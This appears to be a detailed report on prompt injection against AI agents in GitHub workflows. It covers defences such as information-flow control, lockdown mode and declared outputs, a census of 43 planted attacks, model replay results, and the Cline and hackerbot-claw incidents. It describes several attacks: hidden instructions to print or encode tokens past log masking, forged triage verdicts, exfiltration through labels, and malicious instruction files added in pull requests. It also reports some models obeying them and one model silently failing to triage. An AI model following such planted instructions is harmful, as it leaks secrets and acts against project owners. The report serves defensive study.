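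*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model continue as results arrive. FIDES tracks secrecy and integrity labels, and can store an untrusted result in a variable that the planner doesn't read. The planner can ask a separate model a narrow question about the variable, such as whether an issue reports a bug, with a fixed set of possible answers. The paper's tests also used AgentDojo, so they don't measure how FIDES affects task completion with GitHub tools either. GitHub Next mentions FIDES as an approach similar to its own, but gives no completion rate for its own system.

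#### The Rule of Two

Meta (2025) proposed a simpler test in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

The Pac-Man agent had all three. A designer can apply the test on paper, without tags or a monitor, but the test is coarse. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can push code to a public project appears to have only two, yet a hostile issue could still make it damage the project. An owner can avoid this mistake by counting the project's own code as a sensitive system. Meta's post gives design advice but no figures for completed tasks.

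### What GitHub built into its tool server

GitHub has added several of these restrictions to the GitHub MCP server, but not a general rule on where data may go. The owner has to turn on most of the restrictions.

| Control | Date | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of exposed secrets in tool calls | 13 August 2025, on the hosted server | On |
| Read-only mode | Available by December 2025 | Off |
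| Selection of single tools | 10 December 2025 | Off; the server loads its default groups |
| Lockdown mode | 10 December 2025 | Off |

GitHub calls the first control push protection, after an older feature that stops developers from uploading secrets by mistake. It now covers private repositories under GitHub Advanced Security, a paid product, as well as public ones. A person can remove the secret from a blocked call or, in some cases, bypass the block.

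Read-only mode takes precedence over every other setting. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, the server disables write tools even when the user has requested them by name. This would have stopped the Pac-Man pull request, but it would also have stopped pull requests with legitimate fixes.

Tool selection is more flexible. In its December announcement, GitHub gave the example of a user who needs only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read`. Loading the two groups that contain them would add 27 tools. GitHub promoted the feature mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, with reductions of roughly 60 to 90 per cent. It also improves security, because a hijacked agent can't call a tool that the server never offered. But it doesn't limit which repositories a tool can reach, so `get_file_contents` can still read every private file the token covers.

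#### How lockdown mode decides

Lockdown mode filters what the agent reads. The server's code, as documented on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for programs in the Go language, treats an item as safe if any one of these is true:

- a trusted bot created it
- its author currently has push access to the repository
- the repository is private
- the person using the assistant wrote it

The planted Pac-Man issue meets none of these conditions. But the contractor who can write in one private repository always passes. A bot that the server trusts also passes, even when it quotes a stranger.

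This check also depends on whose credentials the server uses, as a 2026 flaw showed. On a server with several users, GitHub's code kept using the first user's credentials to look up authors and repositories. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, it could therefore wrongly judge an attacker's text to be safe for later users. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644*, which appears to describe the same flaw, adds that the protection could fail completely once the first user's token expired, and advises updating to version 1.1.2. The flaw doesn't affect a developer who runs the server alone, because there is only one set of credentials.

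### Declared outputs in Agentic Workflows

GitHub went further in Agentic Workflows, where it controls the whole run. Workflow authors declare which kinds of change the agent may request, and a separate publishing job checks the requests after the agent has stopped. GitHub engineers wrote in March 2026 that the job filters the operations, moderates the content and removes secrets.

Each declaration includes limits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* reference lists defaults of one comment or one new issue per run, and five label calls with up to ten labels each. By default, the agent can comment on or label only the issue that started the run. This matters if a stranger's issue contains instructions to relabel everyone else's.

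The checks also remove HTML comments, escape most mentions of users and replace web addresses outside an approved list with "(redacted)". This stops an agent from leaking data through the address of an outside image, as Duo did, and makes it harder for an agent to leave hidden instructions for the next one.

GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* states that GitHub blocks any change the workflow's author hasn't declared. But according to the reference, a workflow with no declared outputs automatically gets permission to create one issue. If an author leaves the section out, expecting that the agent won't be able to publish anything, the agent can still open a public issue. Setting `create-issue: false` removes the permission.

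The threat-detection job adds an AI check. Authors can change its instructions or, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, turn off the AI check and use only their own scans. In warning mode, the job doesn't stop anything. On 12 July 2026, a run on GitHub's own project reported that the detection engine "failed to produce results". The run flagged the output for manual review but still created the pull request.

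#### Controls on reading and on private data

Agentic Workflows can also limit which repositories and authors the agent reads. By default its tools read the current repository and all public ones. The settings `allowed-repos` and `min-integrity` narrow this, and neither can give the agent more access than its token allows. Items from a user on the `blocked-users` list never reach the agent, even if a maintainer has approved them. An organisation can keep this list in one place for all its workflows.

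For a time, GitHub tracked the source of private data without restricting where it went. GitHub Next wrote in an undated post that its filter therefore couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. According to a June 2026 copy of GitHub's documentation, the software used the list of repositories the agent could read to decide what data other tools would accept. If the list was "all", these tools accepted everything, and if it named a repository, they accepted private data from that repository. The agent could therefore send on anything it could read.

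The restriction on private-to-public flows changed this. GitHub's pull request 45113 (July 2026), which added the opt-out described earlier, names two mechanisms. One appears to limit a run on a public repository to reading public repositories, and the other checks whether a destination is public. The exemption for named servers covers only the destination check, and GitHub's default strict mode does not compile a workflow that switches off both mechanisms. If both work as their names suggest, the first would have stopped the GitLost agent from reading the private file.

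### Why a permitted comment is still an outlet

In the GitLost test, the agent published a private file through the one comment the workflow allowed. SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* quotes a description of the danger as a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its input comes from. Limiting the number of comments does not fix that mismatch.

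GitHub lets an agent put up to 65,000 characters in the body of a new issue, enough to hold eight 8,000-byte files. Filtering addresses out of that text leaves plain source code intact, and scanning it for secrets doesn't detect salaries.

Labels carry much less information. The table shows how many runs an attacker would need to extract a 40-character key, assuming 64 possible values per character, or 240 bits in total.

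| Permitted output | Most data per run | Runs for the key |
|---|---|---|
| One new issue with free text | 65,000 characters | 1 |
| Any combination of 30 existing labels | 30 bits | 8 |
| At most one of four labels | 2.3 bits | 104 |

If the agent can apply one of four labels or none, its choice can encode log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per issue. To get the whole key, an attacker would have to file 104 issues, and the agent would have to encode a piece of the key correctly each time. Maintainers would probably notice. But if the settings allow any label that starts with `area/` and also let the agent create missing labels, the agent can write part of a secret as a label name.

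The agent can also publish text through outputs that the author never declared. When a run fails, GitHub by default opens an issue about it, which can include a reason the agent supplied. GitHub shortens the reason, removes recognised secrets and labels it unverified, but the text is still public on a public project. Even with failure issues turned off, the same kind of text appears in the run's summary.

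### What human approval adds

A person can judge things that a rule on repositories can't, such as whether a sentence reveals an unannounced product. But approval works only if the person sees what matters at the right moment, which is hard in a long session. Suppose an assistant asks the owner to approve each of its 60 calls, reads a private file at call 12 and opens a public pull request at call 47. To catch the leak, the owner has to remember call 12 when reviewing call 47, after 34 harmless requests.

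Tracking the source of data could make the approval much more useful. The software would ask the owner only at call 47, and the prompt could state that the pull request is public and that the session has read a private file. This also suits Meta's rule, which relies on supervision whenever an agent has all three properties. Sixty routine prompts would formally satisfy that rule but provide very little protection.

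Agentic Workflows lets a project require approval after the agent finishes and before its output is published. The workflow's author assigns the publishing job to a GitHub environment, a setting that can require named reviewers to approve a job before it starts. The reviewer can check what the agent has proposed, and the agent can't change the text afterwards because it has already stopped.

If a project receives 300 issues a month and each approval takes 30 seconds, its maintainers spend two and a half hours a month approving the agent's output. That may be reasonable for pull requests but makes little sense for labels, which a maintainer could apply in the same time. The reviewer may also fail to recognise private text, especially if the agent has encoded it or the reviewer doesn't know the project it came from.

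If threat detection stops an output, someone with administrator or maintainer access can replay it from the earlier run. This is useful when the detector was wrong, but a maintainer who sees only a failed job and replays the output without reading it will publish it even if the block was correct.

### A triage agent, configured step by step

Suppose the organisation with 6 public and 14 private repositories wants an agent to label new issues in its public `website` repository. Most of the issues come from strangers. The main settings in GitHub Agentic Workflows would be these:

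```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["myorg/website"]
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  staged: true
  report-failure-as-issue: false
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, documentation, needs-info]
    max: 1
    max-labels: 1
```

1. **Let strangers start it.** The default rule of GitHub on who may start a workflow excludes outside accounts, so the file also needs a line, not shown here, that admits them.

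2. **Keep private code out of reach.** The author adds no personal access token, so the agent can't read the 14 private repositories. The `allowed-repos` line then limits it to `website`, and would still do so if a colleague added a broader token later.

3. **Let it read strangers' issues.** The default author filter would withhold the issues the agent is supposed to sort, and the "unapproved" level that GitHub suggests for triage would still leave out newcomers. This configuration therefore uses "none". It departs from GitHub's advice to review such an agent's output before it takes effect, on the ground that a wrong label does little harm and is easy to correct.

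4. **Allow one label from a short list.** The list has no wildcards, and the agent can't create labels. Because the author has declared an output, GitHub doesn't add its automatic permission to create an issue.

5. **Leave out labels that start or approve anything.** Some projects use a label to start a coding agent. Others use `approval-labels`, which raise a stranger's issue to the approved level. GitHub Next describes a maintainer adding such a label, but GitHub's reference applies the promotion to any issue that carries it. One of GitHub Next's examples is `triaged`, a name that a triage agent might well apply to every issue.

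6. **Turn off failure issues.** This removes one place where the agent could publish its own words. The run summary remains, which is another reason to keep private data away from the agent.

7. **Test before publishing.** With `staged: true`, GitHub writes a preview of each label to the run summary and changes nothing. The maintainers can compare a week of previews with their own choices, then delete the line.

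If a stranger now files an issue telling the agent to publish private code and close every other issue, the agent has no private code to read and no way to close anything. It can still choose the wrong label from the four available, or write something odd in the run summary. A maintainer can correct the label in a few seconds.

The agent also can't ask a reporter for missing details, since that would require a comment. A scheduled job that doesn't use a model can instead post the same question on every issue labelled `needs-info`. A hostile issue could trigger that question unnecessarily but couldn't change its wording.

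## Attacks found on public GitHub

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often on repositories they had set up themselves. In a census completed in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo looked for attacks that people had planted on live projects. They found 43 attacks on agents among 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million, but could not see whether any agent had obeyed the planted text. More is known about the outcome of two episodes from early 2026, a break-in at the coding assistant Cline and a campaign by a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw.

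### Searching 142.7 million items

Two-thirds of the material came from GitHub's API. The researchers collected the title and description of every public issue and pull request opened between 1 June and 30 September 2026, 95.1 million in all. The other 47.6 million items came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and date back to August 2025. All the comments and reviews in the dataset came from GH Archive.

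The researchers searched issues, pull requests and comments for only one form of hidden text, HTML comments. The program that found them used no language model and handled about 4,300 items a second on a laptop, so it could scan the whole collection in around nine hours. A fast language model, told to flag a passage when unsure, then screened the hidden text, and a stronger model checked the flagged passages. The researchers then removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's templates, and people read everything that remained.

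| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Hidden text present, apart from common bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Fast model suspects that the text addresses an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| Some of the text does not come from a template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that the text addresses an AI agent | 2,281 |

Human review mattered most for the attacks. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were real. It put the other 11 real attacks in a milder category. Relying on the model's labels alone would have given about 24 times the real number of attacks.

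The reviewers called a text an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party, whoever wrote it. Text that owners planted to test their own agents didn't count, but text they aimed at visitors' agents did. The reviewers also excluded 11 harmless probes that were openly labeled as security tests. They counted six others that sent data to services such as webhook.site, which record incoming requests for whoever set them up, because both researchers and thieves can use these services. Without those six, the rate would be about one in 3.9 million.

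### What the hidden text was for

The 2,281 confirmed items came from 435 repositories, and very few were hostile.

| Purpose | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | One agent's claim on an issue, so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A rule that agents must not fill in a section meant for a person |
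| Attack | 43 | 2% | An order to print the job's secrets |

Some projects use hidden text defensively. One pull request template includes an instruction for automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title, so that maintainers can see that a machine wrote the contribution. Such traps made up 4 per cent of the defensive items from the four-month crawl. More than half of the defensive items were instructions for agents to leave a person's part of the form alone.

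Hidden text for agents became more common during the crawl, from 7.0 items per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Projects coordinating their own agents caused most of the increase. Attacks showed no trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. One account filed 11 of the June attacks on a single day.

### The 43 attacks

Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. An outsider can easily open an issue, and a triage agent reads it soon afterwards. Attackers typically wrote a short, believable report and put the hidden instructions after it. Some also disguised the instructions. One filed the same request twice, the second time with altered characters that a filter might miss.

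In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran: a triage agent in 17 cases, an agent in continuous integration in 5 and a code reviewer in 2. In the other 19 cases it addressed any agent that read the item.

| Goal | Attacks | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 | Print environment variables or send the job's token to an outside server |
| Make the agent do a side job | 16 | Star the attacker's repositories, or slip a favour into the code |
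| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | Report that an issue has passed a check |

The most elaborate attempted theft was in an issue on Google's Gemini CLI project that appeared to report a crash caused by special characters in an API key. Hidden text in the issue addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by role, referred to a made-up maintenance mode and named the agent's actual shell tool. It instructed the agent to provide an encoded copy of the job's token under a name that looked like the agent's ordinary output. The encoding would have bypassed GitHub's masking of secrets in its logs.

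The side jobs are less varied than their total suggests, because the account with 11 attacks in June had filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue contained instructions for any agent that took on the work to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project before fixing anything. It targeted the agents of people who came to help. Without these 11 attacks, theft accounts for 19 of the remaining 32.

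Another side job targeted a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Players could request features, the bot filed the requests as issues, and the owner's coding agent built them. One request for a new command also told the agent to award the requester a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. The attack required only that the agent treat a player's request as a specification.

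Forged verdicts are dangerous when a project uses an agent's answer to decide what happens next. A hidden note in an issue on Microsoft's `agent-framework` project claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue, and told the triage classifier to give the answers that would let the issue through. If the classifier had complied, the check would have let in the untrusted text it was meant to stop.

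#### Who attacked, and where

The one-in-3.3-million figure is an average that includes many projects nobody attacked. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and Gemini CLI alone received four between March and August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and Gemini CLI's numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first attack and the last, so the rate there was roughly one in 2,000. That is more than a thousand times the average. A maintainer of a well-known project with a public triage agent should expect attempts.

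Nine of the 43 texts named the target agent's own tools or output fields. Those names appear only in a project's workflow definitions, so these attackers had read the definitions first. Most attackers used established accounts rather than throwaway ones. For the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and only two were less than a month old. Some of the attackers may have been researchers or bounty hunters, since several of the targets pay for reports of flaws, but Nakibly and Babo could not determine their motives.

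Projects rarely removed the attack text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online with their hidden part intact. The account that posted the 11 identical issues had deleted 7 of them, and only one attacked project, Microsoft's `wassette`, had removed an item. Many maintainers had closed the issues, but a closed issue keeps its text, and an agent that searches old reports can still read it.

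READMEs contained even fewer attacks. The researchers scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found four attacks. These were two distinct texts, each appearing in a project and in a renamed copy of it. One was the encoded cryptocurrency instruction described earlier. The other was an instruction for coding agents to run a long sequence of downloads and training without asking the user. The researchers found no attacks in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

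### Hidden markers that a stranger could imitate

In the largest group in the census, covering 178 projects, agents or the people who run them leave hidden notes in issues and comments to organise the work. These notes aren't hostile, but they could help future attackers. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94 per cent of them, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3 per cent.

The project `marcusquinn/aidevops` runs several agents that look for work in the same list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name, the time and a random value, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. The agent with the earliest claim takes the issue, and the others move on. In other projects, a script reads a hidden marker and sends the issue to a particular agent, or a workflow posts hidden instructions to an AI reviewer.

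Each marker is plain text in a public discussion, so anyone who can comment can copy it. If the `aidevops` agents checked a claim's form but not its author, a stranger could post false claims and keep the agents away from an issue indefinitely. Markers that grant permission are a greater risk. The researchers found 47 of these in 10 projects, each recording an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check.

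Nakibly and Babo did not inspect the programs that read these markers to see whether they check the author, so it is unclear whether a forged marker would work. They also found no attack that copied a marker a project really uses. The note to Microsoft's classifier came closest, but its author had invented the format. Attackers have little to gain because the median project with such markers has one star. That may change, since the crawl found 11 projects using them in June and 69 in September.

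The researchers recommend that a program accept markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. GitHub's field for an author's relation to the project helps, but it lists members whose membership is private as ordinary contributors. Accepting markers only from listed members would therefore exclude some insiders, while including contributors would let in too many people. A list of named accounts avoids both errors. For approvals, the researchers prefer a visible label or status that only maintainers can set, which works only if the project's triage agent can't apply the same label.

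### Replaying the attacks

To test whether the 43 texts could work, the researchers gave them to five models playing the targeted agents. Each model received an item's title and raw description, with a short prompt suited to a triage agent, reviewer, workflow assistant or coding agent. It could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The tools were simulated, so these requests had no real effect.

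Every model answered each item twice, once with the hidden text and once without it, for a total of 430 responses. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model requested the attacker's action with the hidden text but not without it, which excluded actions the model would have requested anyway. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the responses first. Because it was also one of the five models under test, its judgements needed checking. The researchers checked every response it called compliant and searched the rest for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels.

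| Model | Obeyed | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed 8 of the 43 attacks, one of them only partly. Seven of those were among the 17 attacks that targeted triage agents. It followed 4 of the 8 forged verdicts and 4 of the 19 attempted thefts. In one response it contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables. These results should worry owners most, because a project is likely to choose a cheap, fast model for a job that runs on every new issue.

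Claude Opus 5.5 followed none of the injected instructions, but in about half the cases it returned no answer, which would have left the issue unsorted. An attacker could use this to disrupt a project's triage. Some visible text seems to have had the same effect, since Opus still gave no answer to 6 of the items after the researchers removed the hidden text.

#### What zero out of 43 means

Four models never obeyed, but 43 attempts are too few to show that they never would. A model that obeys such texts with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)⁴³ chance of resisting all 43. A model that obeys one attack in 15 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of resisting them all.

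This calculation assumes that the 43 attempts are independent, which they aren't. Eleven are copies of one issue, and other attackers posted several similar texts in the same project on the same day. The table also shows the result when each group of related attacks is counted once.

| How to count | Attempts | Highest rate still compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack separately | 43 | 6.7% |
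| The 11 identical issues as one | 33 | 8.7% |
| Also any others from the same day, project and goal as one | 28 | 10.1% |

Pooling the four models to claim 172 failures would be even more misleading, since all four read the same texts and three come from one company. The 19 per cent rate for GPT-5.6 Luna is also uncertain. Even if all 43 attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 33 per cent.

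Other features of the test could make its results overstate or understate the risk. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks only by their first step. Real projects use their own prompts and restrictions, which may add or remove protection. The attackers also wrote their texts without seeing these models' replies, whereas a persistent attacker could revise and try again.

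No model obeyed an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This was nearly certain to happen, because the comments contained the attacks and the census had searched issues for no other kind of hidden text. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the eight successes, but it doesn't measure how well a real filter performs. At least one hidden comment has got past GitHub's filter.

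### What the census could not count

The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed the Pac-Man and GitLost issues even if strangers had written them. It also leaves out instructions in commit messages, source code and the configuration files that agents read. It doesn't cover private repositories, where a contractor or someone using a stolen account could plant text that outsiders can't see.

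The researchers found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that there were none. GH Archive held only about 2 per cent of the issues that the crawl recorded in August 2026. If it captured comments at a similar rate, an attack in a comment had about a one in fifty chance of reaching the researchers. The models that screened the hidden text may also have missed attacks, and nobody read the items they rejected.

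The most important gap in the census is that it shows which texts were on GitHub, but not whether an agent read them, obeyed them or leaked anything. The 43 attacks are a lower bound on attempts and provide no estimate of harm.

### Clinejection

An attack did cause harm at Cline, an open-source coding assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could reach the agent through the title alone.

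In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan tested an issue title written to look like a tool error, with a request to install a package. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt on a copy of the repository, though he doesn't give the number of attempts. The triage job couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly versions. An attacker could plant files in the cache that would expose the publishing job's credentials when it loaded them.

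He reported this privately on 1 January 2026, and Cline did not act on the report for 39 days.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Someone opens issue 8904, whose title poses as a performance report and contains an instruction to install a package |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly publishing jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | adnanthekhan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token |
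| 10 February | An anonymous person tells him that they hold working credentials, and he informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the JavaScript package registry |

The date of the issue comes from *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a blog post by the security firm grith.ai. The OSV security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms the time and content of the unauthorised release.

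Version 2.3.0 stayed available for about eight hours. Its only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Rizwan calls this benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project, Cline's own program was unchanged and the company found no theft of user data. The grith.ai post, which LWN (2026) quoted, stresses that OpenClaw has full access to the system, and counts about 4,000 downloads. Automated builds also download packages, so the "4,000 developer machines" in its title may be too high. Both descriptions are fair, because the intruder delivered no malware but could have run any code on the computers that installed the update.

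The evidence that the issue title led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack, found that the title of issue 8904 copied one from adnanthekhan's public test repository. The suspicious failures began three days after that issue appeared. But adnanthekhan wrote that the intruder's first step was unclear and called the triage workflow only the "most obvious path". Cline explained how an attacker could have obtained the token, then described how it was used.

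The census would not have caught this attack, because the instruction was in a visible title. The four perfect records in the replay also don't show that a capable model would have resisted it. Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, followed a request that looked like an ordinary error message, as Claude had when RyotaK tried a similar disguise on Anthropic's own workflow. Many of the texts in the census are easier to recognise because they stated that they were overriding the agent's instructions.

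### HackerBot-Claw

Three days after the unauthorised Cline release, someone created the GitHub account hackerbot-claw. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven public repositories that the account attacked between 21 February and 2 March. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection for workflows. On 1 March the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, issued a warning titled *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026).

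Most of the successful attacks involved no prompt injection. Several workflows ran code from a stranger's pull request with access to the project's own token. Others inserted a branch name or file name into a shell command, the flaw that the census excluded. The most damaging attack, also without prompt injection, was on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a personal access token from a workflow, made the repository private and deleted years of releases.

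The account tried prompt injection on two projects and failed both times. At `ambient-code/platform` it sent pull requests that replaced the project instructions file, which Claude loads at the start of a review, with instructions to alter the README, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both versions and warned the maintainers. The workflow allowed Claude to comment on pull requests but not to change files, so its settings would have stopped the first two actions, but only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

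The other target was Datadog, a monitoring company, whose staff describe the attack first-hand in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper). On 27 February the attacker's account filed two issues aimed at the Claude agent that assigns reports to Datadog's teams. The text contained instructions to put the attacker's label on every open issue and to add an invalid account to the file that names code reviewers. It also mentioned rules from the agent's prompt, so whoever or whatever wrote it had read the workflow. Claude identified both attempts and went on sorting the issues. The workflow had no access to sensitive secrets and couldn't change the code, so following the instructions would have done limited damage.

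Published counts of the campaign's compromised targets differ depending on how uncertain cases are counted. Sharma gives at least four, five and at least six in different parts of a post he updated as events unfolded, and InfoQ (2026) reports five of seven. Hamsen and colleagues later confirmed that the attacker ran commands in another Datadog repository and pushed a harmless commit. Including that case, four break-ins are confirmed and a fifth, at Microsoft, is likely. A sixth, at the RustPython project, ran only part of its payload, and the seventh target was the one where Claude refused.

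Datadog's rules stopped the attacker from changing the main branch after an ordinary workflow flaw had let commands run. They did so without using a model, which contradicts Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked.

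## How far a model can be trained to ignore instructions in an issue

Claude refused to follow the instructions that hackerbot-claw planted in two projects, and four of the five models in Nakibly and Babo's replay obeyed none of the real attacks. Developers train their models to behave this way. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that writes injections. OpenAI uses it to train its models to resist injections and still finish the user's task.

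If this training were reliable enough, an owner could give an agent a broad token and let it read anything. The argument that training can't be the only defence has four premises:

1. An agent has to act on an issue's text to be useful.
2. A request and an attack can have the same wording.
3. An attacker can try again at little cost.
4. One success can be enough.

Invariant Labs argued in May 2025 that security depends on where people use an agent, and that general training can't anticipate what every organisation requires. For example, copying a project's description into a public README is routine if the project is public but leaks information if it is private.

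### Acting on what an issue asks for

Since a good bug report is full of instructions, training can't simply teach an agent to disregard everything outsiders write.

However, an agent can use a report without obeying everything in it, by checking each step against what its user asked for. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to do this with a system called PIPETTE. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), off-the-shelf injections then succeeded in less than half a per cent of attempts on the AgentDojo benchmark. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 per cent to 64.95 per cent.

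Such a check works best when the user's request is narrow. An agent asked to label an issue has no reason to publish a file, but a request to "address" the issues gives the check little to compare the agent's actions against, as with the monitor that Mehta tried on the Pac-Man attack.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on attacks planted in files that their task required them to use. When the user asked the agent to run a project's tests and a test file contained the attack, the attack succeeded in 45 per cent of runs for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 12.5 per cent for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Making the user's request vague or full of typos changed these rates by at most 7.5 percentage points. The planted text was in repository files, so the rates don't apply directly to issues. But an issue's steps for reproducing a bug play a similar part, because the agent can't do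 its task without using them.

### Telling a request from an attack

The Pac-Man and GitLost issues read like ordinary suggestions. The main objection to the second premise is that models have still become good at refusing hostile issues.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real workflows on GitHub's own runners. For each run, a program created a public repository, installed a workflow, filed an issue or pull request containing the planted text, and let the agent work. The program then checked what the agent had written or changed, and deleted the repository. The workflows used Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline's command-line agent. They were the vendors' published versions, except for one trigger that the researchers changed so that Gemini's secrets were available to outsiders' pull requests.

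The study covered eleven attacks and nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7; GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4; and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. All five runs of a combination had the same outcome, success or failure, so the table counts combinations rather than runs.

| Where the planted text was | What the attacker wanted | Combinations that succeeded |
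|---|---|---|
| Issue description | The workflow's token | 0 of 7 |
| Issue description | A list of private repositories | 1 of 7 |
| Pull request description | A token or API key | 1 of 9 |
| Pull request description | A review that misses a planted flaw | 3 of 9 |
| Pull request description | A large bill for the owner | 4 of 4 |
| Agent's instruction file, added in a pull request | A token or API key | 7 of 9 |
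| Agent's instruction file, added in a pull request | A review that misses a planted flaw | 7 of 9 |

None of the Claude or Gemini models followed instructions in an issue. Attacks in pull request descriptions worked somewhat better. A false notice about an internal audit got GPT-4o mini and both Gemini Flash models to overlook a security flaw in the proposed code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer GPT models resisted it, which supports the view that models are improving.

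#### The list of private repositories

The one attack that worked through an issue was on Cline's workflow, which starts when anyone writes `@cline` in a comment and gives the agent the issue's description. The researchers asked for a list of the owner's private repositories in the reply, presenting the request as a routine diagnostic. With GPT-4o mini, Cline complied in all five runs, and anyone who could read the issue could read the list. The job presumably also held a broader credential, since a workflow's own token covers only one repository.

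With the same model and workflow, the issue that asked for the token failed five times out of five. The other issue asked for a list of repositories, which sounds harmless, unlike a request to encode a token and post it. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, so its result doesn't show that current models would publish the list. But harmless-sounding requests are a harder test of a model's judgement, because an owner might sincerely make them.

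#### Why the refusals prove less than they seem to

Five failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is resistant. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4 per cent. They also had a model paraphrase two of the pull request attacks ten times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all twenty versions.

A paraphrased attack still uses the same trick. Claude refused an outright request for the token in an issue presented as a security audit. It refused even in Anthropic's triage workflow, which any account could start and which didn't restrict Claude's tools. But RyotaK had got Claude to leak secrets from this kind of workflow with an issue that looked like an error message.

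The results for instruction files also suggest that the models reacted partly to where the text was. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each load a file of project instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of a run. If an outsider's pull request adds this file, the agent may treat it as the owner's. The researchers compared 14 pairs of attacks that gave a model the same instruction in a pull request's description and in an instruction file. In ten pairs, the model refused the instruction in the description but obeyed it in the file.

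Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the files too, but Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed both attacks that used them. When the researchers moved two of the Claude attacks to other hosting sites, the pull request descriptions also failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face one of them got Claude to reveal a token in all five runs. A model's refusals on one site therefore don't guarantee that it will refuse on another.

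Attackers are also getting better at disguising their text. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking AI models, warned that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Long passages of code and logs are normal in an issue tracker.

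### What developers report for newer models

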